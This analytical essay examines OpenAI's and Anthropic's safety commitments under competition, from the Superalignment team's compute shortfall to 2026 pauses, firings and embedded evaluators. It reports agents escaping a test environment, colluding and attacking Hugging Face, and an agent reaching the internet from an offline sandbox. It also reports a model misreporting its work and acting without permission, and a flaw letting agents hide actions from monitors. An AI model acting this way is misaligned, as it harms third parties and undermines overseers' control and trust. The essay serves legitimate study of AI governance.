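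In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after that, while one said the trouble had been there from the beginning. Without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to win an argument over chips, though the team should not have needed influence to get computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it.

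In April 2024 news broke that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One, Leopold Aschenbrenner, belonged to the Superalignment team, and the other, Pavel Izmailov, had spent time on it, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Sutskever and Leike left in May, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its four-year term and reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Leike, who went to Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

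Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a different approach, with rigorous testing of the models in development, a tight feedback loop, and much less emphasis on theoretical methods for future systems. This is a respectable case for parallel development, and later research on how safety training carries over gives it some support. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't deliver the computing power it had promised.

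In August 2024 Altman renewed the pledge in a looser form. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that he promised at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures. This category can include far more than research on superintelligence.

### Fewer staff and shorter tests

By then, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). The head of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI had set up to watch for catastrophic risks, left that role in July 2024, and the replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left it by April 2025. OpenAI said it had put a committee with rotating leadership in charge and spread the work over several teams (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Candela stayed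 at the company to work on healthcare and said he wanted to get back to building things. Departures like his are poor evidence of a company's priorities, but the loss of nearly half a group is harder to explain by personal choices alone.

Safety testers also had less time. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving them days to examine a new model, down from six months for GPT-4. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and ran them on nearly finished models.

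Automation could have made up for some of the lost time, because a computer can do in a night what once took a team weeks. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet, because a person first has to notice something odd and investigate it.

That same month, OpenAI revised its rules for dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, meaning those that could make existing kinds of severe harm easier to cause. Models that could open up entirely new kinds of severe harm have "Critical" capability and need safeguards during development as well.

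### Two pauses and a cancelled model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

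OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had been very costly and had caused delays. It moved safety research into more secure computing environments before other research. Some other work had to wait this time, whereas in 2023 and 2024 the Superalignment team had reportedly waited for computing power while other work went ahead.

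OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. If the company monitored everything it ran at that rate, monitoring would take up about a sixth of its total computing power. The company could then reach most of Altman's 20% without running any research experiments. Monitoring makes current models safer to run, but it does much less to show how to control a superintelligence.

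A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection reached an outside chatbot. The company had already set other AI agents to look for weaknesses in its systems, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found some form of internet access through almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what improvements would justify reconnecting the models.

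The two pauses add up to about 25 days. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons grow by about 17% in that time. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because it kept some of its work going, though the largest run stayed on hold for longer. Such a delay matters in a race where leads last a few months, but it is far shorter than the years that would be best under some models of racing.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He was probably right, and a company with no interest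 in superintelligence might have made the same choice, so the cancellation is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety. OpenAI also probably lost little by cancelling, since it expected to reuse the underlying model and GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

### Rules for the next model

The rules OpenAI announced in November go further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

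Some safety measures are built into the computers that run the research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room that checks whether each research job has permission to keep running. Every job that uses AI agents needs an approved safety case. After a job is ordered to stop, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all the jobs stop.

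A safety case resembles safety theory in that the builders have to explain in advance why the system will be safe. But the explanation covers only one stage of one model, and it relies on tests, monitoring and security rather than a general understanding of the AI's goals. OpenAI also judges its own safety cases. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. The process will be under the most pressure when a safety case fails just as a rival is about to release a better model.

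California's attorney general doesn't trust OpenAI to do this. In a lawsuit filed two days before the company published the rules, he alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, between the second pause and the new rules, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation. All three had recently warned publicly about the direction of AI development. Wang, for example, had joined 1,385 other people in signing a petition asking the government to slow it down. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that she guessed the signers made up 8–10% of the staff at leading AI companies.

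Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The three warned in a joint letter, covered in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

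OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, writing that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, in which the leaders also praise the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and promise to go ahead with outside assessors.

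Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described the breach. Both accounts could be partly true, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The agreement doesn't guarantee that the remaining staff will speak as freely to METR as before.

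### Outsiders in the building

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The first step of his plan was to place independent evaluators inside the companies, and Altman promised the same that day. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had already tried this on a small scale at OpenAI that summer, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

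Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October and gives six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed in November with an agreement with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look into whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

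The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. Some of METR's terms come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
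|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff only, unless OpenAI is told first |
| Main limits on access | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Selected models and data, no internal chat |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information, though not just because it is unfavourable |
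| What staff say in conversation | Covered by the same publishing rules | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that this is far from the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. She thinks outside researchers need to talk to employees because employees can point out what the researchers have missed. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

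Good access doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either, because the company can decide not to invite it back. METR admitted in its report on the Hugging Face attack that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outside evaluators had affected its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

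### Does a careful company raise its rivals' standards?

Altman's pledge on evaluators is the clearest evidence that one developer's safety commitments influence another's. thezvi describes it as a direct response to Anthropic's, and the timing makes any other explanation for why he made it that day unlikely. But Altman had other reasons to make a similar promise. OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and when it announced the assessors, it cited its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. What OpenAI delivered two months later was also weaker than what Anthropic had done.

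An earlier case looks similar. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, DeepMind and others then published their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements that recur in these policies, including a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Dubach warns in *Two Anthropics* that some of the resemblance may come from large companies responding separately to the same political pressure. That is possible, but Anthropic published first and the others had its example to copy, so it probably deserves some of the credit.

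One developer's decision to hold back a model can also influence others. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own next large models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body for early 2027, and OpenAI wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

So far, companies have mostly copied policies and procedures from one another. These are useful, but a company can adopt them without moving many people or chips away from capability work. It is much harder to find a case where one company increased the share of its effort spent on safety because a rival had done so.

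The benefit also has to outweigh the extra competition. Anthropic built models as good as its rivals' in order to influence them, so they now have to race against a company that didn't exist before 2021. The history of the four companies doesn't show whether better standards have made up for that. Crediting Anthropic with every safety policy written since 2023, without counting how much it has sped up its rivals, would overstate its net benefit.

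### Does competition wear down its own?

Anthropic's record is mixed. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define ASL-4, the fourth of its AI safety levels, by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections in May 2025, it had described which capabilities would put a model at ASL-4, but not the detailed tests meant to give early warning. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that this didn't fully keep the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. Its main list of changes didn't include dropping the promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

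Anthropic still applied the stricter third-level protections to Opus 4 before releasing it. It kept the part of its policy that dealt with a present danger but loosened the part that required it to plan for the next one. Competition may have had nothing to do with this, since Anthropic may have found that its early promise was badly designed. However, the change made it easier to release the model on time, and Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure.

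The evidence from OpenAI is stronger. The company promised computing power for work on a distant problem, but its leaders reportedly refused to provide it while the company was releasing products. OpenAI also shortened its testing as competition intensified. After the Hugging Face attack, it accepted delays, costly monitoring and outside evaluators. So competition doesn't weaken every kind of safety work, and a company can restore some of the safety work it has lost.

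The work that suffered most was research that might take years to produce results and that customers wouldn't miss. The company shifted its priorities back towards safety only after a public failure, and most of the new effort went into preventing similar failures. Learning from failures this way is reasonable if the early ones are visible and small enough to survive, but it gives a company much less reason to work on the risk of a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Sutskever's second company was supposed to escape commercial pressure by having no products to release, but it still needs investors to pay for its chips, and they may not wait as long as the safety work takes.
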